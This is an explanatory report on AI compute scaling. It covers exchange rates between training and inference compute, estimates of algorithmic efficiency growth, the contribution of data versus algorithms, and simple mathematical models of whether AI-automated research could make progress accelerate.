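Language models can use extra compute in two main ways. In repeated sampling, the model makes many attempts and a checker picks out a correct one. In longer reasoning, the model writes more intermediate steps before its answer. Epoch AI's *Trading off compute in training and inference* (Villalobos and Atkinson, 2023) estimates how much training compute such methods can replace. The table shows how much extra compute per answer would make up for less training.

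| Type of task | Compute per answer, multiplied by | Training compute, divided by |
|---|---|---|
| Most language tasks that don't depend on specific facts or narrow skills | 10 to 100 | about 10 |
| Tasks with sequential reasoning or separable parts | 100 to 1,000 | about 100 |
| Tasks with cheap checking and many parallel attempts | 100,000 to 1 million | 1,000 to 10,000 |

They had seen the last case only in coding and formal mathematics. When Villalobos and Atkinson repeated and extended the Hex experiments, the rate of exchange between training compute and compute at the time of use changed as the models approached perfect play. At perfect play, the trade-off disappeared. Two methods used together usually save less than the sum of their separate savings, because they often help in the same way.

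The gains from RL and repeated sampling overlap, as a hypothetical test illustrates. Per attempt, a model has a 50 percent chance of solving each problem in one half of the test and a 0.1 percent chance in the other half. It solves 25 percent of all the problems on the first attempt and 82 percent within 1,000 attempts. If RL raises the success rate on the first half to 90 percent but eliminates the rare successes on the second, the model solves 45 percent on the first attempt but only 50 percent within 1,000.

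Cheng and colleagues found this pattern on most of their tests, especially in mathematics. After RL, models did better on the first attempt but solved fewer problems within 1,024 attempts. One exception was a puzzle called BoxNet, where RL raised one model's success rate from 3.8 to 9.9 percent on the first attempt and from 34 to 51 percent within 1,024 attempts. The value of extra attempts therefore depends on how the model was trained, and an exchange rate measured before RL may not hold after it.

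### Exchange rates for reasoning models

Villalobos and Atkinson made their estimates before developers began using RL to teach models to reason at length. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (2025) expresses the improvement of such models over conventional ones as an equivalent increase in pre-training compute. On science and mathematics tests, early reasoning models improved about as much as they would have with a tenfold increase in pre-training compute. That figure combines the effects of RL and longer answers, so it can't be used to calculate how much training compute can be replaced by compute spent answering.

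*Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), provides a more direct check. To score 70 percent on GPQA Diamond, the hardest part of the graduate-level science test, models with a tenth of the training compute needed 1.6 million tokens of reasoning instead of 111,300. That is 14 times as many, close to Jones's 15 and within the first row of the table. (MIRI gives the difference as 1.4 orders of magnitude, but its token counts imply 1.2.) If the models with less training were also smaller, each token took less compute, and the ratio in compute was lower than 14. The result supports the old estimate, but it covers only one score on one test, so it doesn't offer a general replacement. The unified scaling law of Caballero and colleagues can take the number of inference steps as another input, which would let the rate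 vary with model size and training.

Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, has tried to isolate what models can do without written reasoning. Its *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) measures the length of questions that a model answers correctly half the time when it has to respond at once. Length is expressed both in human working time and in the smallest number of reasoning tokens that OpenAI's o3-mini needs to answer them. Comparing the results with ordinary time horizons would help separate gains in the model itself from gains due to longer answers.

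The exchange rate also determines how a developer should divide its whole budget, the subject of Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training*. Let T be training compute, I the compute per answer and n the number of answers, and suppose performance depends on a·ln T + b·ln I. For a fixed total T + n·I, performance is highest when

T / (n·I) = a/b

Jones's rate gives a/b = ln 15 / ln 10 ≈ 1.18, so training should get about 54 percent of the total. The first row of the table gives 50 to 67 percent. The split doesn't depend on n, but the compute available for each answer does. A company can therefore use far more compute per answer for a small internal group than for millions of customers. Villalobos and Atkinson noted that AI companies might use such internal systems to speed up their own research. The rule applies only within the range where training compute and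 compute at the time of use can replace each other.

### A jump or a steeper slope?

Reasoning models have improved two to three times as fast as other models on three of Epoch AI's four measures of capability. Epoch AI fitted eight curves to several years of data and checked how well each predicted the following six months. On the three measures where progress accelerated, two straight lines described the data best, one for reasoning models and one for the others, with both a jump and a change of slope between them.

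On the fourth measure, based on WeirdML, a single line fit best. That test allows a model only five submissions and no outside tools, conditions that recent RL has not focused on. The data also covered only about a year before reasoning models, so a change would have been hard to detect.

Several other accelerating curves did almost as well on individual measures, so the new rate is uncertain. The three measures that accelerated are concentrated in mathematics and programming, where software can check answers and RL is easiest to apply. Progress on other kinds of work may have accelerated less.

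*METR Time Horizons* argues that the faster growth is temporary. Doubling every 3.5 months instead of every 7 for two years makes horizons about ten times longer than under the old trend, equivalent to two extra years of progress at the old rate. Yet total training compute grew no faster than before. The essay attributes the speedup to developers rapidly expanding RL from a very small base, which used little compute at first but can't continue once RL takes up a large part of the budget.

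Khatri and colleagues cite figures that show how quickly that could happen. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an early reasoning model, used only 3.75 percent as much compute for RL as for pre-training. OpenAI then increased RL compute more than tenfold between o1 and o3, and xAI made a similar jump between Grok 3 and Grok 4. Starting from DeepSeek's ratio, one tenfold increase brings RL to 37.5 percent of pre-training compute, and a second brings it to 375 percent. After that, RL compute can grow only about as fast as the total budget. Under a log-linear law, if RL compute grew fivefold a year instead of a hundredfold, RL's yearly contribution would fall by about 65 percent. Under a sigmoid, the loss could be larger unless developers kept raising the ceiling with better methods, larger models or new problems.

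Part of the gain could also have come from using more compute on each answer. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* points out that a longer task naturally takes more computation, just as it takes a person more time. An increase in compute per task therefore suggests that developers are getting better results through longer reasoning only if compute rises faster than task length.

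Running AI agents strains the supply of chips even if compute per task grows only in proportion to the task horizon. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports in November 2026 that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while compute capacity grew 2.6-fold. If agent capacity keeps growing at that rate while horizons and compute per task both grow tenfold a year, the number of horizon-length tasks it can support falls by about half each year, although each task represents ten times as much human work as the year before.

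A jump alone can't explain the data. A tenfold gain in equivalent pre-training compute equals about 17 months of growth at fivefold a year, but progress would have returned to its old rate after such a jump. The reported doubling time in November 2026 was still about 3.6 months. The acceleration could still be temporary, with the predicted slowdown coming in 2027. The clearest test would be whether horizons keep growing at this rate after RL's share of training compute stops rising.

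## Better algorithms as a multiplier on compute

Developers can get a more capable model by using more compute for training, or by making better use of the compute they have. Researchers measure the second kind of progress by algorithmic efficiency, the factor by which better methods reduce the training compute needed for a given capability. If last year's methods needed 10^25 FLOP to reach some score and this year's need 2.5 × 10^24, algorithmic efficiency has risen fourfold.

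In this section, A stands for algorithmic efficiency, T for training compute and C for capability. A is measured relative to a baseline, usually the methods of some earlier year, for which A = 1. Effective compute, A × T, is the compute that the baseline methods would have needed to match the new model, so a run of 10^25 FLOP with A = 4 has an effective compute of 4 × 10^25 FLOP. A includes improvements in training data as well as in algorithms. It excludes anything that saves time or memory without saving operations, such as FlashAttention, a faster way of running the same calculation.

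### The progress that compute does not explain

Researchers can't observe A directly, so they estimate it the way economists estimate productivity. They work out how much capability should have risen from the growth in compute alone, and attribute the rest to better methods (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*).

On the scale behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, for example, leading models gained 0.55 a year. Within the Llama families, multiplying compute by e (about 2.7) added 0.168 on average. With fixed methods, a gain of 0.55 would therefore take 0.55/0.168 ≈ 3.3 such multiplications, or about 26 times the compute. Actual compute grew about fivefold a year, so the algorithmic multiplier A must have grown by a factor of about 26/5 ≈ 5 a year. Ho and colleagues, who built the scale, get 6 by their main method.

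The result is very sensitive to the slope, because the slope is in an exponent. Llama 2's slope of 0.20 implies that A grows by a factor of 3 a year, and Llama 3.1's slope of 0.12 implies a factor of 20.

Whitfill and colleagues apply the same logic to time horizons and estimate that A grows about 3.5 times a year. Their elasticity of 0.454 gives roughly the same result, since horizon growth of 3.6 times a year then implies 17-fold growth in effective compute, and dividing by the fivefold growth in compute leaves 3.4. If the horizon now grows tenfold a year, as the reports from November 2026 suggest, the same calculation gives 32. That figure would be a poor measure of algorithmic invention, because it would also include everything the formula leaves out, such as a one-off expansion of reinforcement learning or more compute per answer.

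### Estimates from 3 to 20 times a year

The usual figure of 3 times a year comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They collected results for 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, tested on Wikipedia articles and on the Penn Treebank, an older collection of text. They then took Hoffmann's formula for the loss and replaced each model's parameters N and training tokens D with effective amounts that grow with the release year Y:

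N_eff = N·e^(a·(Y − Y₀))

D_eff = D·e^(b·(Y − Y₀))

Y₀ is a reference year, and a and b are the rates at which better methods increase effective parameters and effective data. Since compute is proportional to N × D, better methods alone increase effective compute at the rate a + b. The preferred version of the model, out of about 90, implies that the compute needed to reach a given loss halves every 8.4 months (95 percent confidence interval: 4.5 to 14.3 months).

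Extending this trend from 2014 to 2023 gives a 22,000-fold gain, while physical compute grew about a million-fold over the same period. But according to the 2024 paper, no comparison in its data shows a gain anywhere close to 22,000-fold.

Two rougher figures are close to this one. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) quotes a guess of about 4× per year by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and an estimate of about 3× per year based on falling prices for open models, after removing the effect of cheaper hardware.

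Anson Ho, a lead author of both the 2024 and 2025 papers, now thinks the total is higher. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), he estimates progress across all of training, including post-training, at about tenfold a year. The table gives the main estimates, with ranges from that essay. The ranges are 95 percent intervals or spreads across models, except the last, which is an 80 percent interval.

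| Source | What it measures | Growth of A per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | pre-training, by loss | 3 times | 1.5 to 64 |
| Whitfill and colleagues | mostly pre-training, by time horizon | 3 to 3.5 times | 2 to 40 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025, main method | mostly pre-training, by benchmark index | 6 times | 2 to 50 |
| The same, by "direct observation" | as above | 10 times | 2 to 400 |
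| The same, by ordinary regression | as above | 20 times | 7 to 40 |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | all of training, by judgement | 10 times | 2 to 50 |

The estimates differ partly because they cover different things. The lowest one ends in 2023 and excludes post-training, whereas the move to reasoning models alone improved results on some tests about as much as a tenfold increase in pre-training compute. The way capability is measured also affects the estimates. Developers can aim their training at popular benchmarks, which raises benchmark-based estimates even if models improve less at other work.

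The statistics add more uncertainty. The simplest method is to pick a capability level, find successive models that reached it, and measure how quickly their compute fell. Few models qualify, so a single pair can produce an absurd rate. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used about a fifth of the compute. A fivefold drop every month would compound to a factor of 5^12, or about 244 million, in a year.

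The more elaborate fits avoid such accidents, but they assume that all developers have equally good methods at any given date. If better developers also use more compute, some of their skill will look like an effect of compute. Parker Whitfill has argued that this bias could be large in either direction, and Ho accepts that the true growth rate might be up to nine times slower than his 2024 estimate.

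Distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger one's outputs, causes another distortion. DistilBERT kept 97 percent of its teacher's performance with 3 percent of the teacher's training compute. A database that lists only the small model's compute will show an efficiency gain of more than thirtyfold, although making the small model required training the large one first.

A reasonable central estimate is that better algorithms made pre-training about three times as efficient each year up to 2023. The tenfold figure for recent models is an informed guess, since developers publish too little about their post-training compute for anyone to check it.

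### Gains that grow with scale

If algorithms became ten times more efficient each year, DeepSeek-V3, released in late 2024, would be about a million times more efficient than GPT-2, released almost six years earlier. That is hard to believe because the two models are so similar in design. One explanation is that a few inventions become more valuable as training runs grow.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested this by training small versions of a modern transformer, a transformer with the design choices of about 2017, and an LSTM. An LSTM is an older type of network that reads text one token at a time and was a standard choice before transformers. All the models trained on the same web text and had at most 29 million parameters.

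Most individual improvements were small. Better activation functions, normalisation, position encodings and optimisers each reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of 2. The gains also overlapped, because multiplying them together would make the modern transformer 21.7 times as efficient as the LSTM, but the measured figure was 7.9.

The gain from switching from LSTMs to transformers grew with training compute, T. The loss above a floor of 1.9 fell as T^(−0.093) for the modern transformer, T^(−0.089) for the older one and T^(−0.067) for the LSTM. To match a modern transformer trained with compute T, an LSTM needs compute that grows as T^(0.093/0.067), or T^1.39. The transformer's compute advantage, the ratio of the two amounts, therefore grows as T^0.39, or about 2.4 times for each tenfold rise in compute. In the experiments, it rose from 7.9 at about 10^15 FLOP to 29 at about 3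 × 10^16 FLOP. The two transformers had almost the same exponent, so the improvements made since 2017 reduce the compute needed by about the same factor at every scale.

Gundlach and colleagues then extended the lines to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, their figure for a typical notable model of 2023.

| Change | Gain in efficiency at 2023 compute |
|---|---|
| From LSTMs to transformers scaled by Kaplan's rule | 352 times |
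| From Kaplan's rule to Chinchilla's for balancing model size and data | 3.7 times |
| Other improvements, including mixture-of-experts | 2.6 times |
| All together | about 3,360 times |

The first two rows make up 88 percent of the total on a logarithmic scale, and both depend on compute. At 10^16 FLOP, the same decade of inventions multiplies effective compute by only about 20, which is less than the improvement in hardware over ten years.

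A total gain of 3,360 times from 2012 to 2023 is 2.1 times a year. The 22,000-fold figure covers only the nine years from 2014, so the two totals are only loosely comparable. It works out to about 3 times a year, and better data, which these experiments hold fixed, could account for much of the difference in annual rates.

The growing advantage of transformers is well established within the measured range, but its size at large scale is much less certain because the extrapolation covers five orders of magnitude. If the gap between the two exponents were up to 25 percent smaller or larger, with the measured loss at 10^16 FLOP unchanged, the total would be anywhere from 485 to 35,860. Few people have studied how to scale LSTMs, so better tuning might also reduce the transformers' advantage. The 3.7 in the second row comes from Hoffmann's original constants, and with the corrected Chinchilla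 constants it is about 2.4.

The share of progress that depends on scale could also be larger than 88 percent, because Gundlach and colleagues treat the mixture-of-experts design as a constant twofold gain. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) cites two studies with higher estimates. One estimate is a 7-fold gain at 10^22 FLOP and the other is a 20-fold gain at 10^20 FLOP, and in both studies the gain keeps rising with compute.

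### Advances that need compute to show their worth

The Epoch AI guest essay *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) makes a related distinction between compute-independent and compute-dependent advances. Compute-independent advances help both small and large models, while compute-dependent advances help little, or even do harm, at small scale and bring substantial gains only in large training runs.

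Josephson's team added several algorithmic advances to a version of GPT-2 with 165 million parameters. Layer normalisation, rotary position encoding and FlashAttention together cut the compute needed for training by a factor of about 3.5. Multi-query attention, which reduces the memory a model needs, did not reduce training compute at that size, though it became important in large models. The team estimated from published work that the transformer gives a compute gain of 10 to 50 times at large scale. Josephson concludes that the biggest advances need a lot of compute to develop and validate, so AI systems that do research on a fixed stock of chips would struggle to find them.

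The evidence for that conclusion is weaker than the evidence that gains grow with scale. The team tested only one model size and sorted the advances partly by which published models used them. The transformer also fits the conclusion poorly, because in Gundlach's experiments it was already far ahead of the LSTM at 10^15 FLOP, a tiny training run even by 2017 standards. Small experiments can therefore easily reveal an advance even if its benefit grows with compute.

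Tom Davidson, who models the effects of automated AI research, objected that researchers can extrapolate from small experiments. He added that algorithmic progress has not slowed even though few runs now reach the frontier. Josephson replied that the leading companies' "small" experiments now use dozens or hundreds of top-end chips, more compute than independent researchers can get. He thus concedes part of Davidson's point, because his reply means that promising methods show up well below the scale of a full training run.

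### If compute stops growing

The usual formula treats better methods and more compute as interchangeable:

C = A × T

Cunningham and colleagues contrast it with a deliberately extreme alternative:

C = min(A, T) × T

Here min(A, T) is the smaller of A and T, so better methods raise capability only while there is enough compute to exploit them. The table applies both formulas to the same invented history, with A and T in arbitrary units.

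| Step | A | T | A × T | min(A, T) × T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 100 | 100 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Methods improve tenfold | 1,000 | 100 | 100,000 | 10,000 |
| Compute rises tenfold | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Methods improve tenfold again | 10,000 | 1,000 | 10,000,000 | 1,000,000 |

Under the second formula, the first improvement in methods does not raise capability until compute increases. The tenfold rise in compute then multiplies capability by 100. If compute had stayed at 100, capability would have stayed at 10,000 no matter how much the methods improved.

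Historical data may not reveal which formula is right, because both give C = T² whenever A and T grow in step. Suppose researchers already had methods good enough for any scale and invented nothing more, while compute grew fivefold a year. Under the second formula, capability would grow 25-fold a year. An analyst who assumed the first formula would divide that by the growth in compute and report that algorithmic efficiency was rising fivefold a year.

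A rate of algorithmic progress means little unless one names the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues show how this could matter in practice by considering a series of mixture-of-experts transformers, identical in design and trained with increasing compute. The models' efficiency rises by about 63 percent a year relative to LSTMs, but doesn't rise at all relative to ordinary transformers, assuming a constant twofold gain over them.

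The real relation lies between the two formulas. Cunningham and colleagues interpret Gundlach's results as algorithmic progress of about 1.5 times a year at small scale and 2.5 times a year at the frontier. Forethought, using an earlier version of the same results, calculates that algorithmic efficiency doubled about every 7 months from 2017 to 2025, given how compute actually grew. For someone whose compute stayed at 10^18 FLOP, it doubled about every 13 months, almost entirely because of the switch to transformers. Without another invention of that size, progress at fixed compute would be much slower.

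Gundlach's work shows that no constant multiplier can describe the step from LSTMs to transformers. Cunningham and colleagues go further and write that it shows "conclusively" that C = A × T is wrong, but it doesn't show how far today's methods, at today's scale, depend on further growth in compute. That dependence matters for any model that treats A and T as interchangeable, including Whitfill's model of the time horizon. If A and T are not interchangeable, measurements of how capability responds to compute are a poor guide to how it responds to better algorithms.

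### Could researchers search for small-scale methods?

Researchers may have found methods that suit large runs because their runs were getting larger. A company that expects five times as much compute next year has little reason to look for the best way to use this year's. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that people or AI systems would look for methods that get more out of small runs if there were a lasting limit on compute, as academic laboratories already do to some extent. Economists call this directed technical change, meaning that what people invent depends on what is scarce or profitable.

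One figure in the same paper supports the idea. The training time needed to match GPT-2's loss fell by a factor of 700 from 2019 to 2026, or about 2.5 times a year, though that level of performance is now very modest. Training time is also not the same as FLOP, because faster code can shorten a run without reducing the number of operations. Gundlach found small gains from improvements since 2017, which is evidence against the idea. In the Epoch AI essay, Ho doubts that large gains at fixed compute are easy to find, since researchers would probably have found them already, but he doesn't rule them out.

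Forethought adds that dependence on scale makes past progress a less reliable guide to future progress. If each level of compute opens up its own set of possible methods, the sets available to future researchers could be richer or poorer than the ones that produced the transformer. Freezing compute at 10^32 FLOP might leave far more to discover than freezing it at 10^27.

### Better algorithms or better data?

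The other explanation for fast measured progress is that most of it comes from training data. *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (Millidge, 2025) points to Qwen3, which performs far better than Llama 2 despite having almost the same architecture and training set-up. Llama 2 was trained mostly on ordinary web pages, while Qwen3 was trained on large amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and quiz questions, similar to benchmark tasks. Companies that sell training data have also grown quickly, and two of the largest, Scale AI and Surge AI, each had revenue of around $1 billion.

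Millidge presented this as a judgement from experience and proposed testing it by training old and new architectures on old and new data with the same compute, to see which change matters more. Patel and Han (2026) ran a version of this test in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*. They trained models using combinations of seven published model recipes and seven public text collections, from 2019 to 2025, with up to 10^19 FLOP. Because losses on different texts are not comparable, they scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks.

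Over six years, newer data were worth a factor of 12.0 in compute, or 1.51 times a year, and newer recipes a factor of 3.7, or 1.24 times a year. This supports Millidge, at least for small models. The two gains overlap a good deal in terms of compute saved. Their product is 44, but changing both together gave a factor of only about 15, or 1.57 times a year. Patel and Han describe the gains as mostly independent, but they base this on scores, where adding a data effect to a recipe effect explains 88 percent of the variation.

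The split also depends on the test. Models trained on the Pile, a varied collection that includes scientific papers and computer code, did worse than models trained on an older and much smaller set of web pages, probably because the benchmarks consist mainly of questions in everyday English. A programming test might have reversed that ranking. The experiment also leaves out synthetic data and text written by experts, the kinds of data that Millidge stresses most.

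Gains from better data may shrink with scale, whereas the transformer's gains grow. A small model has little capacity, so it benefits from carefully filtered data. A large one can learn from almost everything, and strict filtering would mean training it on the same text many times. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, cited by Forethought, found that filtering helps less as compute grows and that with enough compute it is best not to filter at all. If so, a factor of 12 at 10^19 FLOP overstates the gain from the same filtering at the frontier.

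If compute is fixed, the data explanation is the more hopeful of the two, because better data can raise capability without a larger training run. However, most of the collections that Patel and Han tested are selections from the same archive of web pages, and the gains from selecting from it again are limited. Further gains from better data would have to come from new sources, such as synthetic text, expert work and practice environments for reinforcement learning.

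## When each generation helps to build the next

Better algorithms have so far come mainly from human researchers, working in growing teams with growing amounts of compute for experiments. AI systems now do part of this work, which turns the chain from compute to capability into a feedback loop. Growth can then speed up, hold steady or slow down, depending on how strongly each step in the loop responds to the one before.

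### The early arguments

The statistician I. J. Good gave the classic argument in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of these activities, so the machine could design a better one, and Good thought an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow. But his premise implies only that each machine can design a better successor, and leaves open how much better. If the second machine is 10 percent better than the first, the third is 5 percent better than the second, and each later gain is half the previous one, the machines keep improving forever but are never more than 22 percent better than the first.

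Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of AI research, added a rate of improvement. *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (Solomonoff, 1985) treated self-improving AI as one of several milestones to be dated. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) summarises the argument for what would follow. Suppose computing speed doubles in two years, and AI systems running on those computers then take over improving them. The doubled speed lets them finish the next doubling in one year, the one after in six months, and so on. The times add up to four years, at which point speed becomes infinite in the model. This assumes that every doubling takes the same amount of research.

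Hans Moravec, a roboticist, later showed that speed can become infinite in a finite time without doubling each generation. If the first generation takes two years and the nth is n² times as fast as the first, all the generations together take 2 × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …), or about 3.3 years. If the nth is only n times as fast, the total is 2 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …), which grows without limit, so speed never becomes infinite.

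In 2010 the philosopher David Chalmers filled the gap in Good's argument by explicitly assuming that the ability to design intelligent systems grows in proportion to intelligence. A machine that is 10 percent more intelligent than its designer is also a 10 percent better designer, so its successor can be about 10 percent more intelligent again, and the gains no longer shrink from one generation to the next.

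Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, recast the question in 2013 as one about returns on reinvestment, meaning how much more thinking power a system gains when it uses its extra thinking power to improve itself. He argued that the evolution of the human brain shows no sign of sharply falling returns. That is indirect evidence at best, since natural selection works very differently from engineering.

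Another philosopher, David Thorstad, objects that good ideas become harder to find. In the standard example, keeping computer chip density on its usual exponential path took about 18 times as much research effort in the 2010s as in the early 1970s. A machine could therefore be a 10 percent better designer than its predecessor and still achieve less, because the easy improvements are gone. This is a strong objection to Chalmers' premise, but it doesn't rule out acceleration, because effort could still grow faster than the problems get harder.

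### The research equation

Economists have a standard equation for this contest, which goes back to work by Charles Jones in 1995. With time measured in suitable units, it is

dA/dt = R^λ · A^(1−β)

- A is algorithmic efficiency, and dA/dt is how fast it rises.
- R is research effort, which combines people, AI systems and the compute they use for research.
- λ measures how well researchers can work in parallel. It is usually below 1, because large teams duplicate work and spend time on coordination. With λ = 0.5, it takes four times the effort to double the speed of progress.
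- β measures how quickly ideas become harder to find. With β = 0.5, a fourfold rise in A halves the percentage growth that the same effort produces. This β is unrelated to the exponent for data in the Chinchilla formula.

Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate:

growth rate of A = R^λ / A^β

If effort stays fixed and β is positive, the growth rate falls as A rises. For growth to stay constant, R^λ has to rise as fast as A^β, which means

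growth rate of A = (λ/β) × growth rate of R

The ratio λ/β is the return to research, the percentage gain in A that a one percent rise in effort sustains in the long run. In the chip example, density doubled about 21 times while effort rose 18-fold, which is a little over four doublings. The return was therefore about 5. Ideas became much harder to find, but each extra percent of effort still went with about five percent more density. (The calculation leaves out the rising cost of chip factories.)

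### Closing the loop

Now let AI do the research. Suppose capability C is a power law in effective compute, and research effort is a power law in capability:

C ∝ (A·T)^q and R ∝ C^p

T is training compute, q is the elasticity of capability with respect to effective compute, and p is the elasticity of research effort with respect to capability. If T and the number of human researchers stay fixed, R ∝ A^(pq). Substituting this into the research equation gives

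dA/dt = k·A^(1 + λpq − β)

where k is a constant. The outcome depends on the total exponent, 1 + λpq − β.

- If it is below 1, A keeps rising but its growth rate falls, so progress fades.
- If it is exactly 1, A grows exponentially at a steady rate.
- If it is above 1, the growth rate rises as A rises, and progress accelerates.

The total exponent is above 1 when λpq > β. Dividing by β gives the same condition in terms of the return to research:

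(λ/β) × p × q > 1

The left side is the strength of the loop, S. Growth accelerates if a one percent rise in A causes, through the loop, a further rise in A of more than one percent.

In the simplest version, better algorithms only reduce the compute needed to run AI systems. Doubling efficiency then doubles the number of AI researchers that the same chips can run, so pq = 1 and the total exponent is 1 + λ − β. Ord points out that this describes a labour explosion rather than an intelligence explosion. He treats it as something of a lower bound, because AI systems could also use their research to make their successors more intelligent.

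Let x be the amount by which the total exponent exceeds 1. The growth rate is k·A^x, so each time A doubles, the growth rate is multiplied by 2^x. Each doubling therefore takes 2^(−x) times as long as the one before, which is 0.87 times as long for x = 0.2 and 1.15 times as long for x = −0.2. The table covers ten doublings, a rise in A of about a thousandfold, when the first takes 12 months.

| | Total exponent 0.8 | Total exponent 1 | Total exponent 1.2 |
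|---|---|---|---|
| 1st doubling | 12.0 months | 12.0 months | 12.0 months |
| 2nd | 13.8 | 12.0 | 10.4 |
| 3rd | 15.8 | 12.0 | 9.1 |
| 5th | 20.9 | 12.0 | 6.9 |
| 10th | 41.8 | 12.0 | 3.4 |
| All ten | 242 months | 120 months | 70 months |
| Infinitely many | never completed | never completed | 93 months |

With a total exponent of 1.2, the times form a shrinking geometric series that adds up to 12/(1 − 0.8706), or about 93 months, so A would reach infinity in under eight years. Nothing real can become infinite, so the equation must stop being accurate before then.

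A loop barely above the threshold looks much like ordinary growth. With a total exponent of 1.05, the ten doublings take 103 months instead of 120, and the infinite series of doublings takes 29 years. Only a very precise measurement of the exponent could distinguish this case from steady growth or gradually slowing growth.

A loop below the threshold can still add a lot of growth when companies keep adding people and chips. Each 1 percent gain from those inputs leads to a further gain of S percent, then S² percent, and so on, for a total of 1/(1 − S) percent. If the loop strength S stayed at 0.5, it would double the long-run growth that the outside inputs produce, and at 0.8 it would multiply that growth by five. If the outside inputs stopped growing, this growth would fade. The first effect of AI systems that do research may also be a one-off jump in speed. Ord notes that doing research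 ten times as fast would fit a decade of progress into each year without changing the shape of the curve.

### When the capability curve bends

The power law for capability gave the loop a constant strength, but other curves do not. Suppose research effort is proportional to capability (p = 1), with λ = 1 and β = 0.5, and let E be effective compute relative to its starting level. Three possible capability curves are

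- a power law, C = E^0.7
- a logarithmic curve, C = 1 + 0.7·ln E
- a saturating curve, C = 10·E^0.78/(9 + E^0.78), which levels off at ten times the starting capability.

All three start at C = 1 with an elasticity of 0.7, so each loop begins with a total exponent of 1.2 and the same growth rate. The table shows how many months each doubling of A takes.

| Doubling | Power law | Logarithmic | Saturating |
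|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 12.0 | 12.4 | 12.1 |
| 2nd | 10.4 | 12.6 | 10.9 |
| 4th | 7.9 | 16.1 | 10.2 |
| 6th | 6.0 | 23.6 | 12.7 |
| 8th | 4.5 | 37.4 | 20.1 |
| 10th | 3.4 | 61.8 | 36.6 |
| All ten | 70 | 274 | 166 |

With these values of λ and β, growth accelerates only while the elasticity of capability is above 0.5. The elasticity drops below that level after a 1.8-fold rise in effective compute on the logarithmic curve, and after a nearly eightfold rise, or almost three doublings, on the saturating curve. An observer who saw only the first two doublings would find the saturating curve hard to tell from the power law, even though growth would soon slow on the saturating curve and keep accelerating on the power law.

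The research equation has a similar weakness, since λ and β need not stay constant either. Epoch AI's *parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* challenges the usual assumption of a constant λ, under which doubling the number of researchers always speeds up progress by the same proportion. Research can be divided into only so many useful tasks that people or machines can do at the same time. In the power-law example, growth stops accelerating once λ falls below 0.71. Automation would test this limit, because it could increase the number of researchers far beyond anything in the historical data. The essay still forecasts that automated research will produce a technological explosion, though possibly a delayed one.

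### How quickly the loop can turn

The differential equation also assumes that improvements feed back immediately, but someone has to design, train and test a new system before it can contribute to the next one. Ord calls the length of this cycle the generation time, and shows that it determines whether growth can become infinite in finite time.

If dA/dt = A² in continuous time and A starts at 1, A reaches infinity at t = 1. If A instead rises by A² once per generation, it goes from 1 to 2, 6, 42 and 1,806. That is faster than any exponential, but A is still finite after any finite number of generations. To reach infinity in a finite time, the loop would have to complete infinitely many generations in that time, so the generation times would have to shrink towards zero quickly enough for their sum to be finite. In that case, A would reach infinity even if each generation added only 1 to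 it.

Such shrinking can't go on for long. In Ord's examples, loops range from seconds, for an AI system that rewrites the software around it, to months for better pre-training and decades for a successor to today's chip-making machines. The shortest loops cover only a small part of what makes AI systems better, so he expects them to run out of improvements quickly if the rest stays the same. He considers the following course plausible:

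1. Human research drives exponential growth at roughly today's pace.
2. AI takes over more of the work and generation times fall, so growth becomes faster than exponential.
3. Generation times reach a minimum, and growth settles at a much faster exponential.
4. Capability approaches a limit and levels off.

The third stage requires every generation to improve on the last by about the same percentage, which diminishing returns could prevent. But the argument about generation times doesn't depend on constant improvement. It shows that growth can be faster than exponential for years without being on course to reach infinity in a finite time.

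Rising growth rates therefore reveal little about where a curve will end up. If monthly growth were 10 percent, then 20, then 30, and so on, A would grow roughly as e^(0.05·t²), with t in months. This is faster than any exponential but finite at every date. Ord concludes that measurements over a limited range can neither confirm nor rule out an explosion without strong assumptions about the rest of the curve. An elasticity above 1 is only weak evidence for an explosion.

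### Why the unit of capability cancels out

Real feedback need not fade just because capability scales such as the ECI are roughly log-linear in compute. The logarithmic loop above faded almost immediately, but that example also assumed that research effort is proportional to the logarithmic score, and there is no reason why it should be.

Let the index be I = ln E, and suppose each extra point multiplies research effort by e^0.7, or about 2. Then

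R = e^(0.7·I) = E^0.7

This is the power-law loop again, with ten doublings in 70 months. The score rises only with the logarithm of effective compute, but research effort rises exponentially with the score, so research effort follows a power law in effective compute. The loop depends on the overall relationship between effective compute and research output, and the capability score is only a convenient intermediate measure.

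The same holds for any change of scale. If researchers replaced C with its square, q would double and p would halve, leaving pq the same. Cunningham and colleagues make this point in a footnote to their own condition. Rescaling changes each elasticity but not their product, so neither Altman's claim that intelligence is the logarithm of resources nor the power law for the time horizon settles whether feedback accelerates.

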